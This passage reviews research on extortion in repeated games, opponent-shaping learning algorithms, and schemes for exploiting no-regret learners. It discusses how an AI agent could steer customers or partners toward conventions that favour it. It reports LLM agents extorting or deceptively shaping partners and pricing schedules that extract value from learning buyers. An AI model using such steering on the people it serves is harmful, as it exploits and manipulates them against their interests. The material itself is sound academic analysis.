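Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016) suspected that 60 rounds were too few to learn how such an erratic opponent works, and that students might demand less fairness from a machine. In *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, 256 students at Zhejiang University played against either the strong extortioner or the strongly generous program. Each game lasted 60 or 500 rounds, plus a random number of extra rounds so that nobody knew when it would end. The researchers told half of the students that they were playing "a fixed computer program" and told the others only that they had a fixed opponent.

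| Experiment | Rounds | Told it was a computer? | Program that earned more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hilbe and colleagues | 60 | No | Generous |
| Wang and colleagues | 60 | No | Generous |
| Wang and colleagues | 60 | Yes | No clear difference |
| Wang and colleagues | 500 | No | Generous |
| Wang and colleagues | 500 | Yes | Extortionate |

The extortioner outscored the generous program only when the game was long and students knew they were playing against a computer. In that case, the extortioner averaged 2.94 points per round and the generous program 2.26. Students facing the extortioner raised their cooperation from 56% in the first 100 rounds to 76% in the last 100. When students didn't know they were playing against a computer, their cooperation with the extortioner declined over the 500 rounds, so the length of the game alone doesn't explain the increase.

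Even in its best case, the extortioner averaged slightly less over the whole game than the 3 points a player gets from steady mutual cooperation. Its average rose above 3 late in the game, reaching 3.13 in the last 60 rounds. Like holding out for 6 in the demand game, extortion is worthwhile only over many rounds.

It is unclear which of these conditions an AI agent would face today. Telling students that they are playing a fixed program removes two reasons to refuse, because they have no person to resent and no hope that the other side will give in. People dealing with a modern AI agent usually know that it is a machine but have no reason to think its behavior is fixed. The experiment can't separate the effect of knowing the opponent is a machine from the effect of knowing it is fixed.

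More recent experiments with language models give mixed evidence. Anwar and Georgalos (2026), in *Playing Against the Machine*, had 234 people play repeated prisoner's dilemmas to study cooperation with OpenAI's GPT-5.2. When they could chat, participants tended to reciprocate with a human partner but to cooperate unconditionally with the AI, and they carried out their threats to punish only about half the time. That would help an extortioner, but this AI opened cooperatively and rarely defected first, so people had little to punish. In *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, people who knew they were dealing with a machine cooperated with fair agents about as much as with humans, but less with selfish ones. They met a new partner in every round, so the selfish agents could not pressure the same person repeatedly.

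### Fairness or habit

Hilbe and colleagues interpret students' lower cooperation with the extortioners as punishment. They argue that confusion can't explain the gap, because the generous programs were just as complicated and rewarded cooperation about as well. But a simpler habit, responding to the program's previous move, explains much of the gap. Over the whole experiment, students cooperated 81% of the time after the program had cooperated and 22% of the time after it had defected. Someone who always followed those two percentages, with no thought of fairness, would cooperate in roughly 37% of rounds against the two extortioners and 63% against the two generous programs. The students actually cooperated in 34% and 68% of rounds.

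This habit can't explain why cooperation with the generous programs kept rising. McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues (2022), in *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, examined this trend in the same data. Against the two strong programs, students started at 31% cooperation. By the last three rounds, they cooperated 85% of the time with the generous program but only 33% with the extortioner. McAvoy and colleagues compared the students with two simulated learners. The selfish learner, which adopts any small change of strategy that raises its own score, learned to cooperate fully with both programs. The other learner accepts changes that either narrow the gap between the two scores or raise their total, and it gives more weight to the gap as the gap widens. Like the students, this learner did not cooperate fully with the extortioner.

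Caring about fairness also helped the simulated learners. When two selfish learners adapted to each other in a version of the prisoner's dilemma, only about 6% of runs ended in mutual cooperation. When one of them instead cared about fairness and the players' total payoff, most runs ended that way, and both players benefited.

Whether out of habit or fairness, many people will forgo income for a long time when they do worse than their partner. The tally-keeping person in the demand game had no such tendency, so an AI may have to hold out for much longer than the estimated 25 rounds. But refusing takes a larger sacrifice in that game. Someone who won't accept 4 against a demand of 6 gets nothing, and the AI loses only 1.5 units for each unit that person gives up. The strong extortioner program lost about 2.6 cents for each cent its partner gave up. A 6-4 split is also less lopsided than a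 surplus three times as large as the partner's, so fewer people would probably hold out against it than the students' resistance suggests.

### Strategies that make extortion unprofitable

Refusal works best against an extortioner who learns from it. In *Outlearning extortioners*, Chen and Fu (2023) fixed the partner's strategy and let the extortioner adapt. They looked for strategies they call unbending, against which an extortioner earns less as it raises its extortion factor.

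The strongly generous program from the experiments is one of them. It makes its own shortfall from 3 three times its opponent's, while an extortioner makes its surplus over 1 a multiple of its opponent's. When the two meet, both relations must hold, and together they determine both scores:

| Extortion factor | Extortioner's average | Unbending player's average |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 1 | close to 3 | close to 3 |
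| 2 | 2.6 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 1.5 |

An extortioner maximizing its own score will therefore lower its factor toward 1, where both players get about 3 points per round. At a factor of 3, the unbending player gets about 0.4 points per round less than the 1.91 it would get by yielding. If the extortioner never learns, the player keeps losing these points and gains nothing in return.

Unbending players don't have to be so generous. One unbending strategy, which earlier researchers found with an optimization algorithm, always cooperates after mutual cooperation and never after exploiting the other player. It cooperates about half the time after being exploited and 12% of the time after mutual defection. In games where the players' combined payoff is lower when only one cooperates than when both defect, some unbending strategies outscore the extortioner.

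This result nearly mirrors Press and Dyson's, because in each the player who keeps a fixed strategy benefits from the other's learning. Chen and Fu also let both players adapt at different rates, and found that unbending players can still bring about fairness and cooperation, even if they learn quickly, as long as they remain partly unbending. They warn that in practice people may not notice that someone is extorting them, and that those who do may stop resisting too soon because yielding benefits them.

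Experiments with human extortioners support that warning. In *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, players could earn a €10 bonus for doing better than their partners. Their partners often defected in response to extortion, but the extortioners didn't become more cooperative. Without the bonus, they would have earned less than generous players did. In *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, one player in each group could replace a partner. Those who used this power to extort earned 27.1 cents per round, compared with 22.1 for those who didn't, and their partners got only 16.1. D’Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021) found in *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff* that people try to extort but succeed only in games where extortion is part of an equilibrium. In other games,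 their attempts only destroyed cooperation. An AI agent that can easily find other customers has some of the power to replace partners that made extortion profitable in the second experiment.

People might delegate their side of such a relationship to an AI model, which could keep refusing without tiring. Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *SODE*, ran the four programs from the 2014 experiment against five small open-weight models. Llama 3.1, a model trained to follow instructions, tended to cooperate more with the extortioners than with the generous programs, which would make it a poor negotiator. Models trained to reason at length mostly ended up in mutual defection with the extortioners, partly for the same reason as the tally-keeping person. One of them, Qwen3, calculated that defecting scores higher in a single round whatever the opponent does, and reasoned no further. After a reminder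 that the best move in one round may not give the highest total, it cooperated much more steadily with the generous programs and still refused the extortioners.

Larger models resist extortion without the reminder. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, de Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 play 20 rounds against opponents that followed a fixed script. The models cooperated in 91% of rounds with generous opponents and 18% with extortionate ones. They often explained that they were playing tit for tat to discourage exploitation, although nothing they did could have discouraged a scripted opponent.

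## Algorithms trained to shape another learner (2017–2026)

Press and Dyson worked out their extortion strategies by hand, for one game. Since 2017, machine-learning researchers have trained programs to discover how to influence another learner. They call this opponent shaping, although the "opponent" sometimes benefits. Much of the work aimed to produce cooperation, because programs that learn independently tend to learn to defect against each other in the prisoner's dilemma. But the same methods can steer a partner toward the convention that suits one side.

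### One step of foresight

Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) introduced the method that started this research, known as LOLA, in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*. It modifies an ordinary learning algorithm. Suppose the numbers θ₁ determine how player 1 behaves, θ₂ does the same for player 2, and V₁ and V₂ are the payoffs the two can expect. An ordinary learner moves its own numbers a small step in the direction that raises its payoff fastest:

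change in θ₁ = δ · ∂V₁/∂θ₁

Here δ is the size of the step. The formula treats θ₂ as fixed, although player 2 is learning too. A LOLA player instead tries to raise the payoff it will get after player 2 has taken one ordinary learning step of size η:

change in θ₁ = δ · ( ∂V₁/∂θ₁ + η · ∂V₁/∂θ₂ · ∂²V₂/∂θ₁∂θ₂ )

The formula adds a shaping term to the ordinary update. In that term, ∂V₁/∂θ₂ measures how much player 1 gains when player 2's behavior changes. The other factor, ∂²V₂/∂θ₁∂θ₂, measures how far player 1 can redirect player 2's next step by changing its own behavior. Their product is player 1's gain from redirecting that step.

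We can see the effect in the demand game by leaving out the demand of 5. Let p be the probability that player 1 demands 6 and q the probability that player 2 does; otherwise each demands 4. The expected payoffs are 4 + 2p − 6pq for player 1 and 4 + 2q − 6pq for player 2. The ordinary term for player 1 is 2 − 6q, so an ordinary learner raises p only if q is below 1/3. The shaping term is η · (−6p) · (−6), or 36ηp. It is positive whenever p > 0, so it pushes player 1 toward demanding 6 regardless of q.

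Suppose both players start by demanding 6 half the time, and η is 0.2. The ordinary term is −1 and the shaping term is +3.6, so a LOLA player demands 6 more often while an ordinary partner demands it less often. The LOLA player ends up with 6 and its partner with 4. If two ordinary learners with equal step sizes play each other, the one that starts out more likely to demand 6 ends up with the larger share.

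Foerster and colleagues left out a term from the full calculation that represents player 1's best adjustment to the strategy player 2 is about to adopt. This is the weaker foresight that "clever" agents have in the bargaining models. *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (2018) restored the term because both kinds of foresight turned out to be necessary for stable learning.

In the prisoner's dilemma that Foerster and colleagues used, each player gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the other player gets −3. Pairs of ordinary learners averaged −1.98, close to the score for constant defection, while pairs of LOLA players averaged −1.06 and learned tit for tat in 81% of cases. When a LOLA player met an ordinary learner, the LOLA player did better, averaging −1.28 to the learner's −1.54, but the learner still did better than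 the −1.99 it got against another ordinary learner.

### What LOLA gets wrong

LOLA can tip a convention that is still forming, but it looks only one step ahead, which is too little to overturn a settled one. Suppose player 1 always demands 4 and player 2 always demands 6. Then p is 0, and the shaping term is also 0 because a player that demands 4 gets 4 whatever the other side does. The ordinary term is −4, so the LOLA player keeps demanding 4. To do better, it would have to demand 6 and earn nothing for many rounds, like the AI that held out for 25 rounds against the person with a tally.

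LOLA also assumes that its partner is an ordinary learner, which is false when two LOLA players meet. In the example with η at 0.2, both players would raise their demands until they always demanded 6. At that point the shaping term (+7.2) outweighs the ordinary term (−4), so neither backs down and both get nothing. *COLA* (2022) describes this behavior as "arrogant" because each player expects to shape the other without being shaped itself. The paper's method looks for a pair of updates in which each player correctly anticipates the other's.

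Another weakness is that a program can represent the same behavior with different sets of numbers, and LOLA may learn different things depending on which set it uses. *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022) reduces this dependence by limiting how much behavior changes at each step rather than how much the numbers change.

Even with these repairs, LOLA still had to know the partner's payoffs and learning rule, which is its most impractical requirement. The basic version also needs direct access to the partner's parameters, which a company can't have for its customers. Foerster and colleagues tested a version that estimates the parameters from the partner's actions in the Coin Game, where two players collect colored coins and each loses points when the other takes a coin of its color. LOLA players picked up coins of their own color about 80% of the time when they had direct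 access to the parameters, but only about 60% when they had to estimate them.

### A whole learning run as one long game

*Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) dropped the formula for the partner's next step. Its method, M-FOS, treats the partner's entire learning process as one long game. In each move, M-FOS chooses a strategy, both players play their current strategies, and the partner updates. After 100 updates, M-FOS adds up its rewards and starts again with a new partner. Over many such runs, it learns which sequences of strategies earn the most reward overall, including those that lose at first.

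The table shows average payoffs against an ordinary learner. Chicken is Schelling's contest between two drivers racing toward each other. If only one swerves, that driver gets −1 and the other gets 1. If both swerve, each gets 0, and if both go straight, each gets −100.

| Method | Prisoner's dilemma: method, partner | Chicken: method, partner |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learning | −1.98, −1.98 | 0.00, 0.00 |
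| LOLA | −1.30, −1.52 | 0.94, −0.97 |
| M-FOS | −0.51, −2.14 | 0.97, −1.03 |

Looking further ahead helped a great deal in the prisoner's dilemma but hardly at all in Chicken. In Chicken, a partner who expects the other driver to go straight does best to swerve, so one push is enough to establish and maintain the convention. In the prisoner's dilemma, a partner can always gain in the short run by defecting, so M-FOS has to keep influencing the partner.

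M-FOS did this by playing tit for tat until the partner was cooperating, then switching back and forth between an extortion-like strategy and outright defection. The partner adjusted in small steps, never caught up, and ended up with less than −2, the least it would have received by always defecting. When Lu and colleagues replaced it with a partner that saw M-FOS's next strategy and immediately found the best response, M-FOS's average payoff dropped from −0.51 to −0.71. The slower partner was easier to exploit, which is the opposite of the Red King effect. This is one comparison in one game, but it suggests that slow learning can be a disadvantage when the other side plans for it.

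M-FOS also exploited LOLA in the prisoner's dilemma, but in Chicken it scored −0.94 to LOLA's 0.87. LOLA drove straight after its first update, and M-FOS's best response was to swerve. A player with less foresight can still win a contest over a convention by committing to a position first. When Lu and colleagues let M-FOS choose its opening strategy instead of starting at random, M-FOS scored 0.5 and LOLA scored −1.5.

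M-FOS was hard to scale up because it used separate networks for playing and for planning. SHAPER, which Akbir Khan and colleagues published in 2024, combined them in one recurrent network, a type that carries a memory from one step to the next. This memory persists while the partner learns, so the same network can respond to the last move and track how the partner has changed.

*Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) corrected a subtler fault in M-FOS, which gave too much weight to the current game and could miss an action's delayed effect through the partner's learning. Learning programs usually update on a batch of games rather than a single one. If a partner averages over 100 games, one action in one game changes its update by only about a hundredth as much as it would if the partner learned from that game alone. But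 the changed partner then plays in all of the next 100 games, so the small influence counts 100 times.

The corrected method, COALA-PG, weighs current and future games properly and doesn't need access to the partner's parameters or learning rule. When both methods used the same kind of network, M-FOS defected against ordinary learners from the start, while COALA-PG kept them cooperating at first and exploited them toward the end.

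COALA-PG also worked in a more complicated game in which players harvest apples that grow only if someone cleans a river. It left more of the cleaning to its ordinary partners. Those partners still earned more than they did alongside the other algorithms, because the river was cleaner and the players spent less time disabling each other.

### Rewarding the partner for good treatment

Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, found a simpler way to shape a partner without simulating its updates. It builds on the advantage of an action, which is how much more a player can expect from that action than from its usual behavior in the same situation. An ordinary learner makes actions with a positive advantage more likely. Advantage Alignment replaces the player's own advantage in round t, A₁(t), with

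A₁(t) + βγ · [ γA₁(t−1) + γ²A₁(t−2) + … ] · A₂(t)

The sum in brackets measures how well earlier rounds went for the player, with older rounds counting less because the discount factor γ is below 1. A₂(t) is the partner's advantage in the current round, and β measures how strongly the partner favors actions that give it higher rewards. The added term favors actions that help the partner if earlier rounds went well for the player, and actions that hurt the partner if they went badly.

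For example, suppose β is 1, γ is 0.9, and only the last round matters. The player is considering an action that would give each side 1 unit more than usual. If the player earned 2 units less than expected in the last round, the adjusted advantage is 1 − 1.62, or −0.62, and the action becomes less likely even though it would benefit the player. If the player earned 2 units more than expected, the adjusted advantage is 2.62. Programs trained this way learned something close to tit for tat in the prisoner's dilemma.

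Duque and colleagues proved that LOLA's shaping term has a similar form under certain conditions. Their method assumes only that the partner tries to raise its payoff and tends to choose actions with higher payoffs, but it must still estimate what the partner gains. When they tested the method in a bargaining game, they made both sides' values public so that it would not have an unfair advantage over ordinary learners. In a game where seven players can exhaust a shared supply of apples, the best of ten trained programs scored 1.63 on a scale where random play scores 0, and no other method scored above 0.94.

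Advantage Alignment's shaping term provably vanishes when both players are already at an equilibrium. This makes the method stable, but it means the method would not disturb an established 5-5 convention in the demand game, even if holding out for 6 long enough would increase the AI's total payoff. Advantage Alignment therefore seems better suited to establishing cooperation than to overturning a fair convention.

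*Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (Duque, Ciuca and colleagues, 2026) applied Advantage Alignment to a simulated economy of companies and investors facing climate damage. With many players, the formula adds up the advantages of everyone else. Under the simulation's original settings, the companies' private interests did not really conflict with the collective interest, so the researchers made mitigation spending 70 times as effective. Advantage Alignment then led to more total wealth than ordinary learning, including versions that rewarded investors for environmental responsibility.

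The evidence for Advantage Alignment is not entirely secure. In *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce the published results of several shaping methods before comparing them in a tournament. They could not reproduce the results for Advantage Alignment, so they left it out of the tournament.

### When both players try to shape

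Two programs that try to shape each other's learning may end up cooperating or defecting, depending largely on whom they met in training. Meulemans and colleagues first trained learning-aware programs against ordinary learners, and the programs learned to extort them. When two of these extortioners then played each other, each pushed the other toward cooperation, and both became cooperative. Groups that mixed learning-aware programs with ordinary learners also reached cooperation, but groups of only learning-aware programs kept defecting because, without ordinary learners, they never learned how their actions could change another player's later behavior.

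This also explains why LOLA players cooperate. A LOLA player simulates its partner taking ordinary learning steps, starting from the partner's actual strategy. When the partner is also a shaper, the simulated partner still behaves much like one after only one or a few steps, so the LOLA player learns that extorting it doesn't work. When Meulemans and colleagues made LOLA look many steps ahead, the simulated partner turned into an ordinary learner, and both players tried to extort each other and did badly. Looking only a few steps ahead therefore helped LOLA players cooperate with each other, even though it limited LOLA against ordinary learners.

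*Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result without designating any program as the ordinary learner. The programs played half their games against one another and half against randomly chosen fixed strategies. They did not know which opponent they faced, so they learned to infer it and adapt within a single game of 100 rounds. Adapting made them vulnerable to extortion by one another, and the mutual pressure led them to cooperate. When the researchers removed the fixed strategies or told the programs which opponent they faced, the programs went back to defecting.

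Shaping is riskier in Chicken. Lu and colleagues found that two LOLA players averaged −85.96, so they crashed in most rounds. In the 2026 tournament, M-FOS and SHAPER, trained only against ordinary learners, kept going straight and scored worse against copies of themselves than any other method did. Lee and colleagues suspect that this training mainly taught the two methods to exploit their opponents. An AI agent that has only bargained with people who give in could have the same problem when it meets a customer's own agent.

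### Discovered rules and beliefs

All the methods so far use either an update formula that researchers designed or a large network that they retrain for each game. Lee and colleagues instead searched for the formula by trial and error. Their method, DUOS, trains a small network that takes what happened in the last match and outputs a change to the player's strategy. They trained it against copies of itself, ordinary learners and a few fixed strategies, then against programs trained to exploit it. After training, the network stays fixed, and its only inputs are the actions and the player's own payoffs.

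DUOS had the highest average score in the tournament across five games, although it won only one of them outright. Across 50 20-round matches of the prisoner's dilemma, it got an ordinary learner to cooperate in 92.9% of rounds while cooperating in only 16.4% itself. Against a copy of itself, it reached 99.8% cooperation in the final rounds.

Lee and colleagues then replayed the games with DUOS using its final strategy from the first match on. The ordinary learner now cooperated in 14.1% of rounds. DUOS had therefore succeeded by changing its behavior as the partner learned, unlike Press and Dyson's extortioner or an AI that repeats a demand for 6. But in the Coin Game, the rule DUOS discovered amounted to ordinary learning, so the search doesn't always find a way to shape the partner's learning.

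*Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* (Sane, Sivachandran and Paleja, 2026) introduces a method that predicts how an action will change the partner's beliefs, rather than the partner's strategy. It models an observer who assigns a probability to each role the agent might have and updates those probabilities by Bayes' rule after every action. The method predicts these updates several steps ahead and adjusts the agent's behavior to encourage beliefs that lead to higher payoffs.

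In the demand game, the possible roles might be "always demands 6" and "will settle for 5", and the method would calculate how each further demand of 6 strengthens the other player's belief in the first role. This is close to the reputation theorem, with an algorithm doing the planning. Sane and colleagues tested it in games such as Avalon, where players hide their allegiance, and it outperformed both ordinary learning and an earlier method built to deceive. The gains were largest where players had to hide their role from enemies and reveal it to allies.

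Beliefs are also a much smaller target than the parameters of a neural network. But the method works only as well as its model of the observer, and the trust games that Camerer and colleagues analyzed suggest that people often learn from results rather than by Bayes' rule.

### A language model that selects the convention

Earlier shaping methods did not fit language models well because they needed special network designs or difficult calculations. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) introduced ShapeLLM, a shaping method adapted to these models. Both players were copies of gemma-2-2b-it, a Google language model with about 2 billion parameters, and each answered with a single token, such as "C" or "D". The partner saw a description of the game and the last round's moves. The shaper also saw a running count of each outcome, carried over from one episode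 to the next.

Each episode lasted 20 rounds. After each one, the partner's training algorithm updated it to increase its payoff per episode. The shaper updated only once every five episodes, using its total payoff over all five, so it could learn to accept a loss in one episode if the partner's next updates made up for it. Garcia Segura and colleagues ran the shaping experiments with five random seeds, and some of the comparisons between ordinary learners with ten. After training, each pair played 100 games. The table gives average payoffs per round.

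| Game | Two ordinary learners | Shaper | Shaper's partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | −0.03 and 0.03 | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag Hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |
| Prisoner's dilemma with a bonus | 1.00 each | 5.88 | 2.86 |

In this prisoner's dilemma, a player who defects against a cooperator gets 4 and the cooperator gets nothing. The shaper therefore defected almost all the time while its partner almost always cooperated. It first cut its cooperation, then held it steady to keep the partner cooperating, and finally reduced it further. In matching pennies, where one player wins if the two choices match and the other wins if they differ, the shaper learned to win nearly every round.

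Chicken is the clearest example of selecting a convention. If one driver goes straight and the other swerves, the first gets 3 and the second gets 1. Each gets 2 if both swerve and −5 if they crash. Ordinary learners averaged 2.00, the same as if both had always swerved, but every run settled on one of the two unequal conventions, about as often in favor of one player as the other. With a shaper, the runs consistently settled on the convention that favored it. Early in training, the shaper began swerving much less often, and its partner adjusted.

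A control experiment by Garcia Segura and colleagues shows that, without shaping, the outcome depends heavily on the starting point. They gave one of two ordinary learners a count of past outcomes in the current episode. It won the better convention in 80% of runs, but not because of the extra information. When they changed the labels on its partner's actions so that the partner started out more inclined to go straight, the better-informed player got 1.00 in every run and the partner got 3.00. A shaper facing that same partner still got close to 3, so taking the partner's learning into account overcame the bad start.

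However, this experiment doesn't fully separate foresight from slowness. In Chicken, the shaper updated a fifth as often as its partner and with a learning rate a tenth as high, so the Red King effect may have helped it. The control varied what the player could see, not how slowly it learned. The shaper's early move toward going straight suggests that it did more than wait. Slowness alone would also hardly explain the result in the prisoner's dilemma, where a slow defector gives its partner no reason to cooperate. A better control would be a player that learns equally slowly but optimizes only for the current episode.

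The Chicken result also looks more durable than the prisoner's dilemma result. In Chicken, a partner used to swerving would lose by going straight, so it has no reason to change even if it keeps learning. The partner in the prisoner's dilemma earns 0.10 by cooperating but could get 1 by defecting. It may have failed to discover this because it had almost stopped trying other actions, and a person would probably notice.

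### Shaping that helps both sides

In Stag Hunt, each player gets 4 if both hunt the stag and 1 if both hunt hare. If only one hunts the stag, that player gets nothing and the other gets 3. Both players prefer the stag convention, but trying for it alone is risky, and 90% of runs between ordinary learners ended with both hunting hare. The shaper led its partner to hunt the stag in every run, and both players' payoffs rose from 1.30 to 3.96.

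The last row of the table shows a similar effect when the players' interests partly conflict. Garcia Segura and colleagues raised the shaper's payoff for mutual cooperation from 3 to 6 and left the partner's payoffs unchanged. The partner could still gain in any single round by defecting, but the shaper taught it to cooperate, and the partner's average payoff rose from 1.00 to 2.86.

Shaping therefore does not have to leave the partner worse off. The convention a shaper selects depends on what its designers reward it for. In the demand game, an agent that weighted both sides' payoffs equally would be indifferent between 5-5 and 6-4, since both total 10. It would prefer the even split only if it also valued equality.

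### From retrained algorithms to people

All of these partners were programs. In most of the experiments, an algorithm updated the partner at set intervals to increase its reward, while ShapeLLM's partner was a model retrained between episodes. The method would work on people only if several other conditions also held.

People would have to respond to results in ways that the agent had learned to predict. The students who faced the extortion programs only partly did, since many refused to cooperate with a partner who earned more. An agent trained only on learners that try to increase their own payoff would not have encountered such refusals. It would also have to infer from a person's actions alone how far they had adapted, without the access to strategies that M-FOS had in its simplest games.

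The agent would also need practice. M-FOS could start over with a new partner after every run, but a company can't reset a customer. It could instead train the agent on simulated people or on many customers in turn. The result would then depend on how well the simulations matched real people, or how similar the customers were.

As with holding out for 6, the relationship has to last long enough. DUOS played 1,000 rounds against each partner, which would take about 19 years at one round a week but about a month at 30 rounds a day. An assistant that someone uses constantly has many more chances to shape their habits than a supplier they deal with occasionally. Self-sustaining conventions like those in Chicken and the demand game probably take less time to establish.

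The need for retraining between episodes may matter least. Weis and colleagues froze the parameters of a program that had learned to adapt within a game, then trained a new program against it. The new program learned to extort the frozen one by exploiting the way it still adjusted from round to round. People also adjust during an interaction, so an agent would not have to wait for a separate period of learning. But the new program had trained against that one partner over many games, and the partner could not leave or decide that the terms were unfair.

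## Earning more than open commitment would pay (2018–2026)

An AI that holds out for 6 in the demand game eventually gets what it could have had immediately by openly committing to that demand. Against some learners, a steering agent can do better than open commitment by behaving one way until the learner has adapted, then changing its behavior and profiting until the learner adjusts. Since 2018, computer scientists have worked out in which games this is possible, how much the agent can earn, and which learners are vulnerable.

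### Free at first, expensive later

The work began with auctions. *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* (Braverman, Mao and colleagues, 2017; presented at a conference in 2018) considered a seller who offers one item per round to a single buyer. A search engine is in this position when a company is the only bidder for the advertising slot on searches for that company's name. The item's value to the buyer changes at random each round, and the buyer chooses its bids with a no-regret learning algorithm. An earlier study found that most of the Bing advertisers it examined bid roughly as no-regret learners would.

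In one example, the item is worth 1 to the buyer in a quarter of the rounds, 0.50 in another quarter, and 0.25 in the remaining half. With a fixed price, the seller can earn at most 0.25 per round, or 300 over 1,200 rounds, and prices of 0.25, 0.50 and 1 all earn that amount. The seller could instead accept only bids of 1, but charge nothing for the item in the first 600 rounds and 1 in the last 600.

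The buyer keeps a separate running total of gains and losses for each value the item can have, and bids 1 as long as the total for that value is positive. When the item is worth 0.50, a bid of 1 gains 0.50 in the free half and loses 0.50 in the expensive half, so the total doesn't fall to zero until the very end and the buyer keeps overpaying. When the item is worth 0.25, each loss is three times as large as each earlier gain, and the buyer stops bidding at that value after 200 expensive rounds. The seller therefore collects 1 unit in each of rounds 601 to 800 and in about half of the last 400 rounds, for a total of about 400. The buyer ends up with 150 units, half of what it would have kept at a fixed price of 0.25.

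The seller can take almost all of the item's value (600 units in this example) by offering more bid levels, each with its own free and expensive periods. The same schedule works however the buyer's values are distributed, so the seller doesn't need to know them. *Selling to Multiple No-Regret Buyers* (Cai, Weinberg and colleagues, 2023) extended the result to auctions with several buyers.

A buyer who never bids more than the item is worth is harder to exploit, but the seller can still earn more than a fixed price would bring by starting with a high price and lowering it later. In the example, the seller accepts only bids of 0.50 for 400 rounds and then accepts bids of 0.25 as well. When the item is worth 1, the buyer has gained so much from bidding 0.50 that it never switches to the lower bid. The seller earns 350 units.

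A buyer who has just had 600 free rounds can't tell whether a high price is the new normal or an anomaly. As Braverman and colleagues point out, going on overpaying for hundreds of rounds seems foolish to us only because we know the price schedule.

### Learners that follow the totals

These schemes work against what Braverman and colleagues call mean-based learners, which almost always play an action whose total past payoff is the highest or close to it. In a game of T rounds, a mean-based learner plays an action with a probability of at most γ if that action's total is more than γT behind another's, where γ is a small number that shrinks toward zero as the game gets longer. With 1,000 rounds and a γ of 0.05, the learner would play an action that trails by more than 50 units with a probability of at most 5%.

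Many standard no-regret algorithms are mean-based. Multiplicative weights, for example, plays each action with probability proportional to e^(η × total), where the step size η determines how strongly the learner reacts to differences between totals.

The person in the demand game who always makes the demand with the highest tally is also mean-based, but isn't a no-regret learner. Durmann and Kleber (2026) explain in *Mean-based algorithms* that regret measures how well an algorithm has done so far, while the mean-based property concerns what it will do next. A steering agent mainly needs to know what the learner will do next.

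### Where commitment is the limit

Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, extended the question from auctions to general two-player games. They first showed that a steering agent can always get close to its Stackelberg value against a no-regret learner, as long as no action of the learner's is matched or beaten in every case by another. The agent repeats its commitment strategy, like the leader that demands 6 every round. If the learner has two equally good responses, the agent adjusts its mix slightly so that the response the agent prefers becomes strictly better for the learner and any other adds to the learner's regret.

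In a constant-sum game, the agent can't earn more from a no-regret learner than it would by openly committing to a strategy. The learner does about as well as if it had played the best response to the agent's average behavior all along. Because the two payoffs always add up to the same number, the agent is left with no more than it would have earned by committing to that average.

The Stackelberg value is also the limit when the learner has only two actions, say Left and Right. The learner's regret for not always playing Left comes entirely from the rounds when it played Right. If that regret is near zero or negative, Right was about as good as Left, or better, against the agent's average behavior in those rounds. The same is true of Left in the rounds when the learner played Left. In each group of rounds, the agent therefore earns about what it would get by committing to its average behavior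 there, and no commitment can earn it more than the Stackelberg value.

The language-model shaper far exceeded this limit in the prisoner's dilemma, but its partner wasn't a no-regret learner, since it kept cooperating when defecting would have earned it more.

### An example over 1,000 rounds

The argument for two actions does not hold for three, because an action can look bad overall and still be the best one in the rounds that matter. Deng and colleagues built a game that exploits this. In each cell, the first number is the agent's payoff and the second is the learner's.

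| | Learner plays Left | Learner plays Mid | Learner plays Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent plays Top** | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| **Agent plays Bottom** | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The agent prefers the outcome where it plays Bottom and the learner plays Right, but it can't achieve this outcome by commitment, because the learner plays Mid if the agent commits to Bottom. The next table shows the result of each possible mix.

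| How often the agent commits to playing Top | Learner's best response | Agent's payoff per round |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 50% | Mid | −2 |
| Between 50% and 91% | Right | 0 at 50%, less as the share of Top rises |
| More than 91% | Left | 0 |

The Stackelberg value is therefore 0. (At exactly 50%, Mid and Right are equally good for the learner, and the table assumes that it chooses Right.)

Suppose the agent plays Top for 500 rounds and Bottom for the next 500 against a learner that always picks the action with the highest total. *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) tracks the totals through a version of this example. The calculation here ignores the first round, when all three totals are zero.

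| | Left's total | Mid's total | Right's total | Agent's earnings so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After 500 rounds of Top | 50 | −500 | 0 | 0 |
| After 50 rounds of Bottom | 0 | −450 | 0 | 0 |
| After 450 more rounds of Bottom | −450 | 0 | 0 | 900 |

During the first 500 rounds, Left has the highest total, so the learner plays it and the agent earns nothing. When the agent switches to Bottom, Left loses 1 unit per round. Its lead is gone after 50 rounds, and the learner moves to Right. Mid would now be the best response, but its total is still 450 below zero because of the first 500 rounds. Mid takes 450 rounds to recover, and the agent earns 2 units in each.

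The agent averages 0.9 per round, compared with 0 under open commitment. Its average gets closer to 1 if Left's payoff is below 0.1 and the game is long enough. If the learner uses multiplicative weights with a step size of 0.1, it shifts more gradually from one action to the next, and the agent averages about 0.73 over 1,000 rounds.

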